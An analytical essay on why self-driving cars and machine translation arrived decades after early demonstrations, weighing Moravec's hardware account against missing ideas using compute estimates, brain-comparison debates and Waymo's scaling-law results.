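# Why driving and translation took AI so long: computing power, intrinsic difficulty and rare cases

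## What needs explaining, and what would count as an explanation

Self-driving cars and machine translation are two of the oldest practical aims of artificial intelligence (AI). Each had a striking early demonstration and drew confident predictions of success within a few years, but then took decades. Both now work well enough for everyday use, translation on any phone and driving in parts of some cities. Explanations for the delay fall roughly into two groups. Some people blame the computers, which for most of that time were far slower than today's. Others think the tasks required abilities that nobody knew how to build. The disagreement matters for forecasting. Computing power has grown fairly steadily for decades, so forecasters who think computers were the obstacle can put a rough date on the next success, while those who think ideas were missing have no similar trend to extrapolate.

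### Two histories

In July 1995 Dean Pomerleau and Todd Jochem, researchers at Carnegie Mellon University, rode from Pittsburgh to San Diego in a minivan called Navlab 5. A computer followed the road with a camera and steered for 98.2 per cent of the 2,849 miles, while the two men worked the accelerator and the brake. Twelve years later the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the US military, held its Urban Challenge on a disused air force base in California. Eleven driverless cars had to obey traffic rules, merge and park among other vehicles. Six finished the course of about 60 miles, and Carnegie Mellon's came first.

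Google hired engineers from the leading teams and in 2009 began the project that became Waymo, now a sister company. Sergey Brin, Google's co-founder, said in 2012 that ordinary people would have self-driving cars within five years. Elon Musk, the head of Tesla, promised a hands-off drive from Los Angeles to New York by the end of 2017, and later promised a million robotaxis (taxis without drivers) in 2020. None of this happened on time. CarScoops (2026) recalls that in 2025 Musk expected robotaxis to reach half the US population by December, which did not happen either. Uber and General Motors had already given up their own robotaxi projects.

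Waymo opened rides with nobody at the wheel to the public near Phoenix in October 2020. It reported its first million miles without a human driver in early 2023 (Waymo, 2023), and its published count had reached 271.3 million by the end of June 2026. That is about eight doublings in some forty months, and the count is if anything low, because it covers only five areas and leaves out the newer cities. *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities* (Compton, 2026) counted 14 cities in September 2026. *Waymo opens robotaxi access to teens in six US cities* (UA.News), which relays a TechCrunch report, gave 15 markets by December and over 500,000 paid rides a week in 2026, up from about 50,000 a week in May 2024. California's own data for September, presented in *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026), show 1,528,823 rides in that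 state alone, though the car was empty on nearly half the miles.

Waymo does all this with few cars. A recall in November 2026 covered its whole fleet, which *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) puts at 4,488 cars. Americans drive somewhat more than three trillion miles a year, so they cover Waymo's total mileage through June in about three quarters of an hour.

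Waymo cars that carry the public have no supervisor on board. Staff at remote centres respond to requests for help from the cars, for instance about which lane to take past an obstruction. Waymo also chooses where its cars go, and in November it took them off all US freeways after California had barred them from freeways in the state, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*.

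Tesla started later, and its figures need more care. Its robotaxis first carried passengers in Austin, Texas, in June 2025, with an employee on board to supervise the software. By August 2026 the Austin fleet appeared to be running without these employees (Bonk, 2026, *Tesla's Robotaxi Fleet Might Finally Be Driving Around Austin Unsupervised*). Tesla claimed 380,000 unsupervised miles in July (Compton, 2026, *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with 'zero notable incidents'*) and nearly 2 million by the end of September (UA.News, *Tesla names timeline for unsupervised FSD launch in the US*). AutoGuide's *NHTSA Reports 8 Tesla Cybercab Crashes, Including One At High Speed*, an article written with AI, cites Tesla's safety report for a figure of 3.11 million by mid-October. A fast-growing fleet could have added more than a million miles in under three weeks, but Tesla may also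 have used different counting methods for the two figures. In December the company announced 10 million "autonomous" miles, and Kothari, in *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles*, could not tell whether that included supervised miles. Based on the 3.11 million figure, Waymo has driven nearly ninety times as far as Tesla without a driver.

Tesla's service covered parts of six metropolitan areas in October, and in one of them, the San Francisco Bay Area, state rules required a safety driver in every car, as UA.News also reports. The Cybercab, a two-seater with no steering wheel or pedals, has carried public passengers in Austin since September 2026 and in Dallas since 19 November, according to Teslarati's *Tesla Cybercab without steering wheel and pedals expands public rides to Dallas* (2026). In mid-November Tesla had more vehicles than Waymo on the Texas register of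 driverless vehicles, 1,507 against 1,321, but Teslarati's *Tesla's Cybercab fleet just had its biggest day ever* (2026) adds that a registered car is not necessarily carrying passengers.

Translation has the longer history. In January 1954 researchers from IBM and Georgetown University showed reporters a computer that translated some sixty Russian sentences into English, using a vocabulary of 250 words and six rules of grammar. Léon Dostert, who led the Georgetown side, thought the problem might be largely solved in five years, perhaps three. In 1966 a committee advising the US government found machine translation slower, less accurate and twice as expensive as human translation, and most of the funding ended. Programs with hand-written rules remained in use for narrow tasks such as translating weather bulletins. Around 1990 a group at IBM began to work out translations from the statistics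 of texts that existed in two languages. Google put a statistical system on the web in 2006, and ten years later started to replace it with neural networks, the kind of program people now use to translate menus, messages and contracts.

The length of the delay depends on what counts as its end. For driving, the end could be the first public service without drivers (2020), a service in fifteen cities (2026), or a car that can drive anywhere a person can, which nobody has built. The first public service is the most useful choice, because the size of a fleet also depends on costs and permits, which have little to do with computers or ideas. For translation, the natural equivalent is output that ordinary readers use unedited.

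The demonstrations cannot serve as end points, because one successful trip is weak evidence that a car drives safely. Human drivers on the city streets where Waymo operates have about 3.77 injury crashes per million miles, according to the benchmark that Waymo uses. At that rate, a driver would expect 0.011 such crashes over the length of the 1995 trip. A driver twenty times as dangerous would expect 0.21 and, if crashes happen independently, would have an e<sup>−0.21</sup>, or 81 per cent, chance of having none. Much of the wait after 2007 was for cars that could already complete a drive to become able to do so every time.

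### Compute, data and algorithms

A neural network is a program that passes numbers through layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by adjustable weights, adds up the results and passes on the sum, usually after a further simple step. The adjustable numbers are called parameters. A network with its parameters filled in is usually called a model, and its size is the number of parameters it has. ALVINN, a network that steered an earlier Navlab vehicle around 1990, took in a camera image of 30 by 32 points. It passed these 960 numbers to 4 intermediate units, which fed 30 output units that stood for steering directions from hard left to hard right. That makes 960 × 4 + 4 × 30 = 3,960 weights, whereas large models today have hundreds of billions.

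Compute is the number of arithmetic operations a system can use. Engineers measure the total in FLOP (floating-point operations) and the rate in FLOP/s (FLOP per second). Each time the network runs, it performs about two operations per weight, a multiplication and an addition. ALVINN therefore needed about 8,000 FLOP to choose a direction from one image, and would have needed 80,000 FLOP/s to process ten images a second.

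Developers have to train a network before it is useful. They run it on an example, measure how far its output is from the right answer, and shift every parameter slightly in the direction that reduces the error. Because they have to calculate those shifts, each example takes about three times as much computation in training as in use. Training ALVINN on 10,000 examples would take roughly 240 million FLOP. Training compute is the computation used for this one-off process, which developers today run in data centres. On-board compute is the operations per second and memory available in the vehicle, which it needs throughout every trip. A developer can therefore have plenty of training compute but little on-board compute.

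The data are the examples, either recordings of the road paired with what a human driver did or sentences paired with their translations. The algorithm includes the arrangement of the layers, the rule for adjusting the parameters and whatever the programmers put in by hand. "Ideas" here means algorithms together with the knowledge of which ones are worth trying.

### Two accounts, and two meanings of "difficult"

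On the hardware account, progress was slow mainly because computers were too weak for methods that would otherwise have worked. Anyone who defends this account should be able to name a method of the time that needed only a faster machine. On the difficulty account, progress was slow mainly because the task demands abilities that known methods lacked, whatever the hardware. Its defenders should be able to name the missing ability and say when a method first had it.

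The phrase "intrinsically difficult" is ambiguous, because it can describe the task or the methods. The difficulty of sorting playing cards belongs to the task. Ten cards can lie in 3,628,800 orders, and one comparison of two cards at best halves the possibilities, so no method that works by comparing pairs can guarantee to sort them in fewer than 22 comparisons. Long multiplication in Roman numerals, by contrast, is laborious because of the notation, and switching to Arabic numerals removes that difficulty.

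If driving is hard in the way that sorting is, because every method needs some minimum number of operations, then it was as hard in 1995 as in 2020. This difficulty cannot by itself explain why success came when it did, since something else had to change. It is also compatible with the hardware account. If every possible method of driving needs a vast number of operations per second, then driving is intrinsically hard, and nobody managed it in 1995 because computers were too slow. The real rival to the hardware account is the claim that the engineers of 1995 were using unsuitable methods, and that a faster computer would only have run those methods faster.

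### The counterfactual test

To tell the accounts apart, we have to ask what would have happened with different hardware or different methods. The hardware account is right if the methods of 1995 could have driven safely on today's computers, while today's methods would have failed on the computers of 1995. The difficulty account is right if the old methods fail on any computer and the new ones would have run well enough on the old machines. Researchers can test some of this by running old programs on new computers, or by limiting new programs to the computing power of old ones.

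The test must limit how much extra compute it allows. With unlimited compute and a way to check the results, blind search through all possible programs could in principle solve almost any task, so the hardware account would be true of almost every task and explain nothing. A fair test allows earlier developers only as much compute as developers had when they succeeded. It must also specify whether earlier developers get later data, because a translation program from 1990 running on a 2020 computer would still have had no web full of text to learn from.

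The awkward case is when both answers are no. In an invented example, a driverless service needs cars that handle 99.9 per cent of road junctions correctly.

| | Old ideas: hand-written rules | New ideas: a trained network |
|---|---|---|
| **Old computer** | 94% | 90% |
| **New computer** | 95% | 99.99% |

Running the rules on a faster computer helps little, since it mostly produces the same wrong decisions sooner. The network does badly on the old computer because only a tiny network fits. Opening the service takes both the network and the faster computer. On the old computer, the network looks worse than the rules, so a sensible engineer of the time would have dropped it.

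If a service needs both a new computer and a new neural network to work, the share of its success due to compute depends on how we count. If we start with the old computer and the old rules, adding the new computer alone doesn't produce a working service, so the network added next seems to deserve all the credit. If we add the network first, the computer seems to deserve it all. If we instead start with the working service and remove either one, all of the success is lost, so each is credited with 100 per cent and the total is 200 per cent.

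Dividing credit into percentages that sum to 100 makes sense only when the factors' separate contributions add up to their joint contribution. If new computers let a translation office produce 30 more pages a day, new programs 50 more, and both together 80 more, then three eighths of the gain is due to the computers. In the table, compute and ideas each contribute nothing to opening the service on their own, and together they contribute everything. The economist Lloyd Shapley devised a rule for dividing credit in such cases, which averages each factor's contribution over all the orders in which the factors could be added. Here it gives half to compute and half to ideas, but the equal split comes from the rule's symmetry. If data is counted as a third indispensable factor, the rule gives each factor a third, so compute's share falls by 17 points even though the history hasn't changed.

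We can still explain the timing. Suppose that strong enough computers arrive in 2010 and good enough ideas in 2018. Success needs both, so it comes in 2018. Computers ten years earlier would not have changed that date, while ideas ten years earlier would have brought success forward to 2010. The wait for ideas therefore explains why success took until 2018, even though we can't say what share of the success we owe to ideas.

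That answer assumes that the ideas would have come in 2018 regardless of when fast computers arrived. But researchers may have found them only by experimenting for eight years on the fast machines of 2010. If so, fast machines in 2000 would have let them find the ideas in 2008 and succeed ten years earlier. The ideas would still have arrived last, so a historian who looked only at which ingredient came last would blame them for a delay that hardware had caused. We therefore have to ask twice what more compute would have done, first holding the ideas of the day fixed and then letting researchers learn from the better machines.

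## The claim that AI does what people do on weaker hardware

The best-known defender of the hardware account is Hans Moravec, a roboticist who in the 1970s was trying to make a cart at Stanford University find its way by camera. People see and move without effort, and so tend to suppose that seeing and moving take little computation. Moravec thought they take an enormous amount, which brains supply and the computers of his day could not. He made the case in *The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE* (1976) and again, with new estimates, in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998). In outline the argument is this:

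1. People use a great deal of computation to see, move and understand speech.
2. A well-written program needs roughly as much computation as the brain does for the same job.
3. The computers that researchers had were far below that level.
4. So programs did these jobs badly because the computers were weak, and they will do them well once computers catch up.

The three premises show at most that no program could have matched people on the old computers. Matching people on new ones also requires someone to write the right program. Moravec had two answers to this. First, he thought the programs largely existed already. In 1976 he wrote that there were "known brute force solutions to most AI problems", and that the only obstacle was the computing power needed to run them. Second, he argued that fast machines make good programs easier to find. He compared AI with early aviation. With a weak engine,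 only a nearly perfect wing will fly, but with enough power even a shingle will, and its builders can then improve it by trial and error.

### An objection from 1976

Moravec's first estimate started from the eye, which takes in about ten images a second, each of about a million points. He guessed that the visual system performs a thousand simple operations on each image, such as sharpening the edges, which makes 10,000 whole-image operations a second. The PDP-10, the usual computer in AI laboratories, took 160 seconds to do one, so it was 1.6 million times too slow. Because a program could skip parts of the picture, he divided the gap by about ten, but a second calculation, based on the number of neurons in the brain, raised it back to roughly a million.

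*Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec* (1976) followed within three weeks. It is unsigned, but the file comes from the directory of John McCarthy, who ran the Stanford laboratory. It accepted that the shortest path to AI might include Moravec's millionfold increase, but saw no guarantee that the ideas of the time would suffice "with even a billion times the present processing power". It called his claim about known brute-force solutions "simply false". By Moravec's own figures, a PDP-10 could put one image through all thousand operations in 160,000 seconds, or about 44 hours, and a newer model could do it in nine hours. It argued that Moravec had already used several times that much computer time, so if he knew a brute-force solution to vision, he could have demonstrated it on one photograph.

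This is a good objection, because a slow computer cannot steer a car but can take hours to study a photograph. Figures from AlexNet, the neural network that won the leading image-recognition contest of 2012, settle much of the dispute. AlexNet performs about 1.4 billion operations to classify a photograph. At a million operations a second that takes 23 minutes, given enough memory for the network's 60 million parameters, which no PDP-10 had. Slowness alone therefore did not prevent anyone in 1976 from recognising the objects in a photograph by computer. But nobody had the values of the parameters. Finding them by training took 1.2 million labelled photographs and about 5 × 10<sup>17</sup> operations, which would have occupied the same machine for nearly 16,000 years. The critic was right that nobody knew the solution, but finding it did take far more computing power, as Moravec had argued.

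### From the retina to the whole brain

In 1998 Moravec started from the retina, the layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye, which picks out edges and movement before it passes signals to the rest of the brain. Robot vision programs do the same thing, so he could compare the two directly. A retina makes about a million such detections ten times a second, and a program needs about 100 instructions for each:

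1,000,000 detections × 100 instructions × 10 per second = 10<sup>9</sup> instructions per second

Engineers at the time measured speed in MIPS, or millions of instructions per second, so matching a retina takes 1,000 MIPS. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so matching the whole brain would take about 100 million MIPS, or 10<sup>14</sup> instructions per second. Moravec expected a computer this powerful to cost about $1,000 in the 2020s.

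He also listed what computers had managed to see at each speed.

| Speed | What a program can do at this speed | Moravec's evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 MIPS | Track a white line or a white spot | Thirty years of computer vision |
| 10 MIPS | Follow complex grey patches | Cruise missiles, early self-driving vans |
| 100 MIPS | Follow a road | The long Navlab trips |
| 1,000 MIPS | Sense the rough layout of a space in three dimensions | Several stereo-vision programs, one of them his own |
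| 10,000 MIPS | Find solid objects in clutter | Programs that pick parts out of a bin |

The last line is a fair extrapolation. The bin-picking programs took about an hour at 10 MIPS, which is 36 billion instructions, so a 10,000-MIPS machine would finish in 3.6 seconds. In this case, a faster computer makes a useless program usable without any new idea. But the list stops at a ten-thousandth of the computing power Moravec estimated for the human brain. Following a road is also a small part of driving, and Moravec himself put the computer Navlab used for it on a par with a housefly's brain.

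Moravec checked his total against chess. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, examined 200 million positions a second, and ordinary chess programs used about 16,000 instructions per position. That made Deep Blue equivalent to about 3 million MIPS, a thirtieth of Moravec's figure for the brain. Moravec found it plausible that Kasparov used his brain for chess with an efficiency of one thirtieth, and concluded that the numbers agreed. But nobody had measured Kasparov's efficiency, and a hundredth or a thousandth would have sounded just as plausible. Better programming later replaced most of Deep Blue's hardware. In 2009 Pocket Fritz 4, a program running on a mobile phone, won a tournament in Buenos Aires at grandmaster strength while examining fewer than 20,000 positions a second, a ten-thousandth of Deep Blue's number. If each position took the same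 16,000 instructions, Kasparov's efficiency would be about one in 300,000.

*Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper* (Robin Hanson and others, 1998) collects readers' objections and Moravec's replies. Anders Sandberg preferred to scale up from the retina to the brain by number of neurons rather than volume. The brain has 1,000 to 10,000 times as many neurons as the retina, which gives only 10<sup>12</sup> to 10<sup>13</sup> instructions per second. (Sandberg wrote that Moravec's figure might be too small, but by this estimate it is too large.) He then counted the signals that pass between small groups of neurons in the cortex and arrived at 10<sup>16</sup>. Moravec defended volume on the ground that one large neuron uses as much of an animal's resources as two small ones, so evolution should get the most computation out of each cubic millimetre, whatever the number of cells. He granted that the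 retina might be unrepresentative in either direction.

His own estimate also changed. In 1976 he equated a brain with a million PDP-10s, or about 10<sup>12</sup> instructions per second, a hundredth of his later estimate. If computing power doubles every one or two years, a factor of 100 shifts the predicted date by seven to thirteen years. He also predicted in 1976 that a million dollars would buy a brain's worth of computing in about ten years. By the prices in his 1998 paper, a million dollars in the mid-1980s bought about 100 MIPS, a ten-thousandth of what his 1976 estimate required. The forecast failed because computers were more expensive than he expected, so it is not evidence about whether the programs would have worked.

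### Whose computer sets the pace?

Between 1960 and 1990 computers in general became about 100,000 times more powerful, while AI made disappointing progress. In *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3* (1998), Moravec reconciles this with the hardware account by arguing that AI researchers hardly benefited from the increase. By his account, they worked on $10 million machines in the mid-1960s, $1 million machines in the 1970s, and $10,000 workstations by the late 1980s. Funding shrank, more groups shared it, and the speed available to one program stayed at about 1 MIPS for thirty years. After 1990 researchers had no cheaper class of machine to move to, and the speed began to double every year, reaching 500 MIPS by 1998. In those years programs learned to read print and take dictation, and Navlab drove across the country.

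This history is Moravec's best evidence because it is close to an experiment. For three decades, researchers tried new ideas while their computers stayed the same, and they made little progress. The 1990s are harder to interpret because computers were not the only thing that changed. One of his examples is Sphinx II, a Carnegie Mellon speech recogniser that in 1992 could handle any English speaker and a vocabulary of several thousand words. It ran on faster hardware than its predecessors, but it had also learned from hundreds of hours of speech that thousands of volunteers had recorded.

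Hanson, an economist, asked whether Moravec's argument was about the typical researcher's computer or the best one any researcher had. If progress depends on the typical computer, a government could speed it up by dismissing most researchers and giving the rest supercomputers. If it depends on the best, Moravec needed to show that nobody in AI had a fast computer before 1990. Moravec replied that the few fast machines in AI laboratories were of little use. He had spent part of 1992 adapting his robot program to a Connection Machine with 4,096 processors, and never got more than 40 MIPS out of it, while the workstation on his desk did 20. He also calculated that giving all the equipment to 1 per cent of the laboratories would increase their computing power a hundredfold and put them about seven years ahead, but he expected the political reaction to cut the field's funding by 90 per cent.

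Hanson pointed out that on Moravec's logic even this would be a bargain. Moravec then worked out a model in which a thousand researchers start with 100 MIPS each, the price of computing halves every year, and human-level AI needs 100 million MIPS. They get there in year 20. If the same budget pays for only ten researchers with a supercomputer each, the hardware is ready in year 14, but Moravec doubted that ten people could get through enough trial and error by then. This was a large concession, because if ten people with adequate computers would still fail, then discoveries are scarce too, and the date when hardware catches up is only the earliest possible date of success. Hanson added that the model lacked its main component, a rule for how the number of discoveries depends on people and on machines. If more people could make up for lost time, the best plan would be to stop all research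 and hire millions of researchers on the day the hardware became cheap.

He also objected to Moravec's choice of examples. Moravec had shown progress keeping pace with hardware in chess, image analysis, and the recognition of speech and handwriting. Many AI researchers had avoided these fields because they saw that progress there was limited by computing power, and had chosen problems where the limit seemed to be how much a program knew. Moravec answered that those researchers had mistaken the conscious part of thought for all of it, and that the intuition underneath needs trillions of operations per second "as well as Terabytes of accumulated knowledge". Hanson asked whether faster computers would speed up the collection of that knowledge. Moravec hoped that a commercial robot industry would gather the experience as it grew, which would depend more on customers and the number of robots in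 use than on faster chips.

### Driving at 10<sup>14</sup> operations a second

Cars allow a more direct test. In April 2019 Tesla presented Hardware 3, a computer it had begun to install in all its new cars, and gave its speed as 144 trillion (1.44 × 10<sup>14</sup>) operations per second, slightly more than Moravec's figure for an entire brain. Tesla counted additions and multiplications of low-precision numbers, most of which can take only 256 values, whereas Moravec's instructions can also fetch data, compare two numbers or jump to another part of the program. For simple vision the difference is small. A filter that detects an edge in a patch of 7 by 7 points needs 49 multiplications and 49 additions, close to Moravec's 100 instructions. Tesla's figure is also a maximum, and it adds up two chips, one of which was meant to take over if the other failed. The comparison is accurate to within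 perhaps a factor of ten.

Moravec's figure covers everything a brain does, and driving presumably takes only part of it. If driving takes 1 per cent, a car needs 10<sup>12</sup> operations per second, which a single graphics card could deliver by about 2010. If it takes 10 per cent, a fast enough card came out around 2016, and if it takes the whole brain, the date is 2019. Waymo opened its driverless service to the public in 2020, so the estimate is rather good for an extrapolation from the retina. How much of the delay hardware explains, though, depends on the share. Hardware explains almost all of it if driving takes the whole brain. If driving takes 1 per cent, something else held it up, because on-board computers were fast enough ten years before Waymo's service opened, and a research car carrying a rack of machines had enough computing power even earlier.

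Two forecasters and a critic had a similar argument in 2023. In *Transformative AGI by 2043 is &lt;1% likely*, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023) multiplied a chain of probabilities to get a 0.4 per cent chance that AI would be able to do nearly all human work at competitive cost by 2043. They put the chance of the necessary algorithms being ready in time at 60 per cent, and cited self-driving cars as a sign of how slowly such development goes. They also estimated the brain's useful computation at 10<sup>20</sup> to 10<sup>21</sup> FLOP/s, at least a million times Moravec's estimate.

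The AI researcher Paul Christiano objected that these two claims undercut each other. As he read the forecasters' numbers, there was less than a 15 per cent chance that software in 2043 would match a brain using 10<sup>17</sup> FLOP/s. If driving takes a tenth of a brain, a car would need 10<sup>16</sup> FLOP/s by that standard, and the cars of 2023 had about 10<sup>14</sup>. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders should therefore have expected self-driving to fail because the hardware was too weak, even with good algorithms. In that case its failure was not evidence that algorithms were missing. Christiano later argued only that driving takes more than 1 per cent of the brain, since the visual system is large and an emergency on the road engages all of it. Even 1 per cent of the forecasters' figure is 10<sup>18</sup> to 10<sup>19</sup> FLOP/s, at least 10,000 times what the cars had. His general view was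 a modern version of Moravec's. He guessed that the methods of 2013 could do nearly everything that AI did in 2023, given much more compute and some fiddling, and he noted that nobody gets to see how easy a problem would be with plenty of compute.

Sanders called this an excellent argument, admitted that he was reluctant to accept it, and offered three replies. First, early algorithms waste computation, so a forecast for driving should have run from 10<sup>14</sup> to 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP/s, and success at the bottom of that range would be surprising but not stunning. Second, the cars of 2023 were brittle. They kept to mapped areas, and he thought they were far worse than people at handling unfamiliar signs, heavy snow or a firefighter waving traffic past a burning car. He suggested that brittle driving might take 0.1 per cent of a brain and robust driving 10 per cent. Third, a developer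 can reduce the computation a car needs on the road by giving it more practice, so a car that drives well on 10<sup>14</sup> FLOP/s after millions of miles is less impressive than one that does so after a hundred miles.

The reply about brittleness is not enough, because 0.1 per cent of 10<sup>20</sup> is still 10<sup>17</sup>, a thousand times the speed of the car's computer. Sanders therefore has to rely on the wide range, and a forecast that spans nine factors of ten rules out very little. The point about practice is stronger, because part of the brain's size may be there to make learning quick, and a car that learned elsewhere would not need that part.

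Much therefore depends on how much computing a brain does. Joe Carlsmith's report for the foundation Open Philanthropy, *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020), is the most thorough attempt to estimate this. One of his methods counts signals at synapses, the junctions between neurons. A brain has 10<sup>14</sup> to 10<sup>15</sup> synapses, each receives 0.1 to 1 signals a second, and he allowed 1 to 100 FLOP for the effect of each signal. Multiplying the low values gives 10<sup>13</sup> FLOP/s, and multiplying the high ones gives 10<sup>17</sup>. After comparing several methods, he thought it more likely than not that 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP/s is enough to match a brain, given the right software. Christiano understood Allyn-Feuer and Sanders to allow 1 to 10 million FLOP per signal, and this assumption accounts for most of the gap between their estimate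 and Carlsmith's.

| Estimate for the whole brain | Operations per second | 1 per cent of that | A car with 10<sup>14</sup> has |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sandberg, by neurons | 10<sup>12</sup>–10<sup>13</sup> | 10<sup>10</sup>–10<sup>11</sup> | 1,000 to 10,000 times as much |
| Moravec (1998) | 10<sup>14</sup> | 10<sup>12</sup> | 100 times as much |
| Carlsmith, probably enough | 10<sup>15</sup> | 10<sup>13</sup> | 10 times as much |
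| Sandberg, by signals | 10<sup>16</sup> | 10<sup>14</sup> | the same |
| Allyn-Feuer and Sanders | 10<sup>20</sup>–10<sup>21</sup> | 10<sup>18</sup>–10<sup>19</sup> | a 10,000th to a 100,000th |

If driving takes about 1 per cent of a brain's computing power, Navlab's 1995 computer, at 10<sup>8</sup> instructions per second, was at least a hundred times too slow by the estimate in every row of the table. The hardware explanation is therefore well supported for that period, unless programs can be far more efficient than brains. For cars since 2019, only the last row still implies too little computing power, and its estimate has become harder to believe. Sanders did not expect a Waymo car to cope well in a new city, and the service has since spread to about fifteen cities. Waymo prepares each city before it opens there, so this is not yet the robust driving Sanders had in mind. Still, Tesla's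 driverless taxis work with a computer only several times as fast as Hardware 3. Either a brain does far less than 10<sup>20</sup> useful operations per second, or driving needs a tiny share of them, or programs can drive much more efficiently than brains.

### Do programs and brains work alike?

The last possibility contradicts Moravec's second premise, that programs and brains need similar amounts of computation for the same job. *The cost of thinking is similar between large reasoning models and humans* (2025), by Andrea de Varda, Evelina Fedorenko and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), gives the premise some indirect support. The researchers gave seven kinds of problem to people and to reasoning models, AI systems that write out intermediate steps before they answer. They timed the people and counted the tokens (words and pieces of words) in the models' steps.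 Problems that took people longer also took the models more tokens. The same held between kinds of problem. Arithmetic took the least time and the fewest tokens, while puzzles that involve working out how a coloured grid changes took the most of both.

The finding shows which problems take more work than others, but not how much work they take. A model with 100 billion parameters performs about 200 billion operations for each token. If it performed a thousand times as many, the correlation with human times would be the same. The models also learned from text that people wrote, and may have learned from it to explain hard things at greater length. The problems also require deliberate thought, while driving requires little. A simple steering network like ALVINN does the same number of operations on every image, whether the road is empty or crowded.

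Moravec himself gave a reason to doubt that programs and brains are equally efficient at seeing and moving. In his book *Mind Children* (1988) he observed that it is easy to make computers match adults at draughts or intelligence tests, but hard to make them match a one-year-old at perception and movement. Others named this Moravec's paradox. He explained that natural selection has refined the parts of the brain used for seeing and moving over hundreds of millions of years, while abstract reasoning is recent and the brain does it clumsily. In 1998 he estimated the brain's power as equivalent to 10<sup>14</sup> instructions per second, but a person's capacity for general calculation as less than one. A pocket calculator can therefore beat people at sums with a tiny fraction of the brain's computing power, while a program for vision may need as much power as the visual system has, or more.

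That fits the record of driving fairly well, and Moravec took it as support for the hardware account. In *Ripples and Puddles* (2000) he allowed that existing computers might already be fast enough for reasoning, but called the same idea "preposterous for sensing". The paradox is also consistent with his opponents' view. If evolution found unusually good algorithms for vision, engineers may have lacked those algorithms and used faster computers to compensate. The retina comparison can't settle this, because engineers already knew how to copy that part of the visual system. Multiplying the retina's figure by 100,000 assumes that they could copy the rest with proportionally the same computing power.

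Richard Sutton, a pioneer of machine learning, argued for the importance of computing power without comparing computers to brains. His essay *The Bitter Lesson* (2019) describes how researchers in chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision built their own understanding of the task into their programs. This helped at first, but general methods of search and learning, which kept improving as computers got faster, eventually did better. Moravec had noticed the same pattern in programs that read print. On 10-MIPS computers, the good ones used hand-designed detectors for parts of letters. Once computers passed 100 MIPS, programs that learned typefaces from examples began to replace them. On this view, more hardware also changes which methods are worth pursuing.

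Rodney Brooks, another roboticist, answered Sutton the same month in *A Better Lesson*, arguing that human ingenuity had only moved elsewhere. People still design the structure of each network, and they collect and label the examples, of which a network needs far more than a child does. His main illustration was the convolutional network, whose designers built in the knowledge that an object is the same wherever it appears in the picture. He is right that this was a human idea, but it dates from the 1980s. Convolutional networks did not overtake hand-designed programs at recognising objects in ordinary photographs until 2012, when AlexNet was trained on two graphics cards in about a week. It took that long for computers and collections of photographs to become large enough for the idea to work well.

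## Computing power in training and in the car

A shortage of computing power, either for training or in the car, could have delayed driverless cars. Developers can train on as many machines as they can afford to rent and wait weeks for the result. But the computer in the car has to respond within about a tenth of a second, on battery power, even where there is no mobile signal.

### What more training buys

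The most detailed evidence on training comes from Waymo. In *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning*, Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues (2025) trained 84 networks on recordings of Waymo's safety drivers steering by hand, covering about 447,000 hours and 5.6 million miles. Other software first works out where the road, the traffic lights and the other road users are, and the networks receive this information instead of images. Each network uses five seconds of it to predict how eight road users will move over the next eleven seconds. It works much like a language model, choosing one small movement at a time from a fixed list. The researchers measured each network's loss, which is high when the network gives a low probability to what people did.

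The loss fell as a power of the training compute C, down to a constant:

L(C) = aC<sup>b</sup> + L<sub>∞</sub>, where b is negative

L<sub>∞</sub> is the loss that would remain with unlimited compute. Part of it may come from real unpredictability, since nobody knows for certain whether a pedestrian will step off the kerb. The researchers suspect that most of the loss comes from the limited data, the overlap between examples and the sparse description of the scene.

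They also looked for the best way to divide a training budget between a larger network and more examples. As the training compute C increased, the best number of parameters grew as C<sup>0.63</sup> and the best number of examples as C<sup>0.44</sup>, with uncertainties of 0.08 and 0.06 in the exponents. With ten times the compute, the best network is therefore about 4.3 times as large and learns from about 2.8 times as many examples.

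For the same training budget, the best driving network was about 50 times smaller than the best language model. Because training compute is roughly proportional to size times data, the driving network must train on about 50 times as much data. Baniodeh and colleagues suggest that most driving is uneventful, often straight ahead, so a network needs a lot of data to learn the less common situations. They also suggest that driving requires less stored knowledge and more spatial reasoning than language. They tested neither idea, and language may be the exception. Earlier work they cite found that the best model size differs by a factor of 10 to 100 between kinds of data, with language needing the largest models.

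A lower loss on recorded drives does not guarantee better driving, because a network's mistakes change what it faces next only when it is steering. Baniodeh and colleagues therefore gave their networks a route and had them drive in a simulator for 30 seconds at a time. Ten times a second, the network generated 128 possible paths, and a simple rule chose one that was close to the others and made good progress. A run failed if the car collided or got much further or much less far than the human driver had. As training compute increased, the number of failures fell along the same kind of curve as the loss.

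Waymo's *New Insights for Scaling Laws in Autonomous Driving* presents this as the first sign that more data and compute can improve driving in the real world. The evidence is fairly weak. The largest training budget was little more than 100 times the smallest, a range the researchers consider too narrow to establish a power law for failures. Some of the failures were harmless differences in pace, and half-minute simulations provide little information about accidents that happen once in a million miles.

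The training runs were also surprisingly small. Judging by the researchers' remarks about their budgets, the runs ranged from about 10<sup>18</sup> to somewhat over 10<sup>20</sup> FLOP. A run of 10<sup>20</sup> FLOP takes about 200 times the compute used to train AlexNet, so 400 graphics cards from 2012 could in principle have done it in about a week. A large company could therefore have afforded to train one such network about eight years before Waymo opened its public service. But the network's design, the transformer, dates from 2017, and Waymo needed years of driving to collect the recordings. Developers also needed compute to train the vision software and to try many designs that failed.

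### More data or a larger network?

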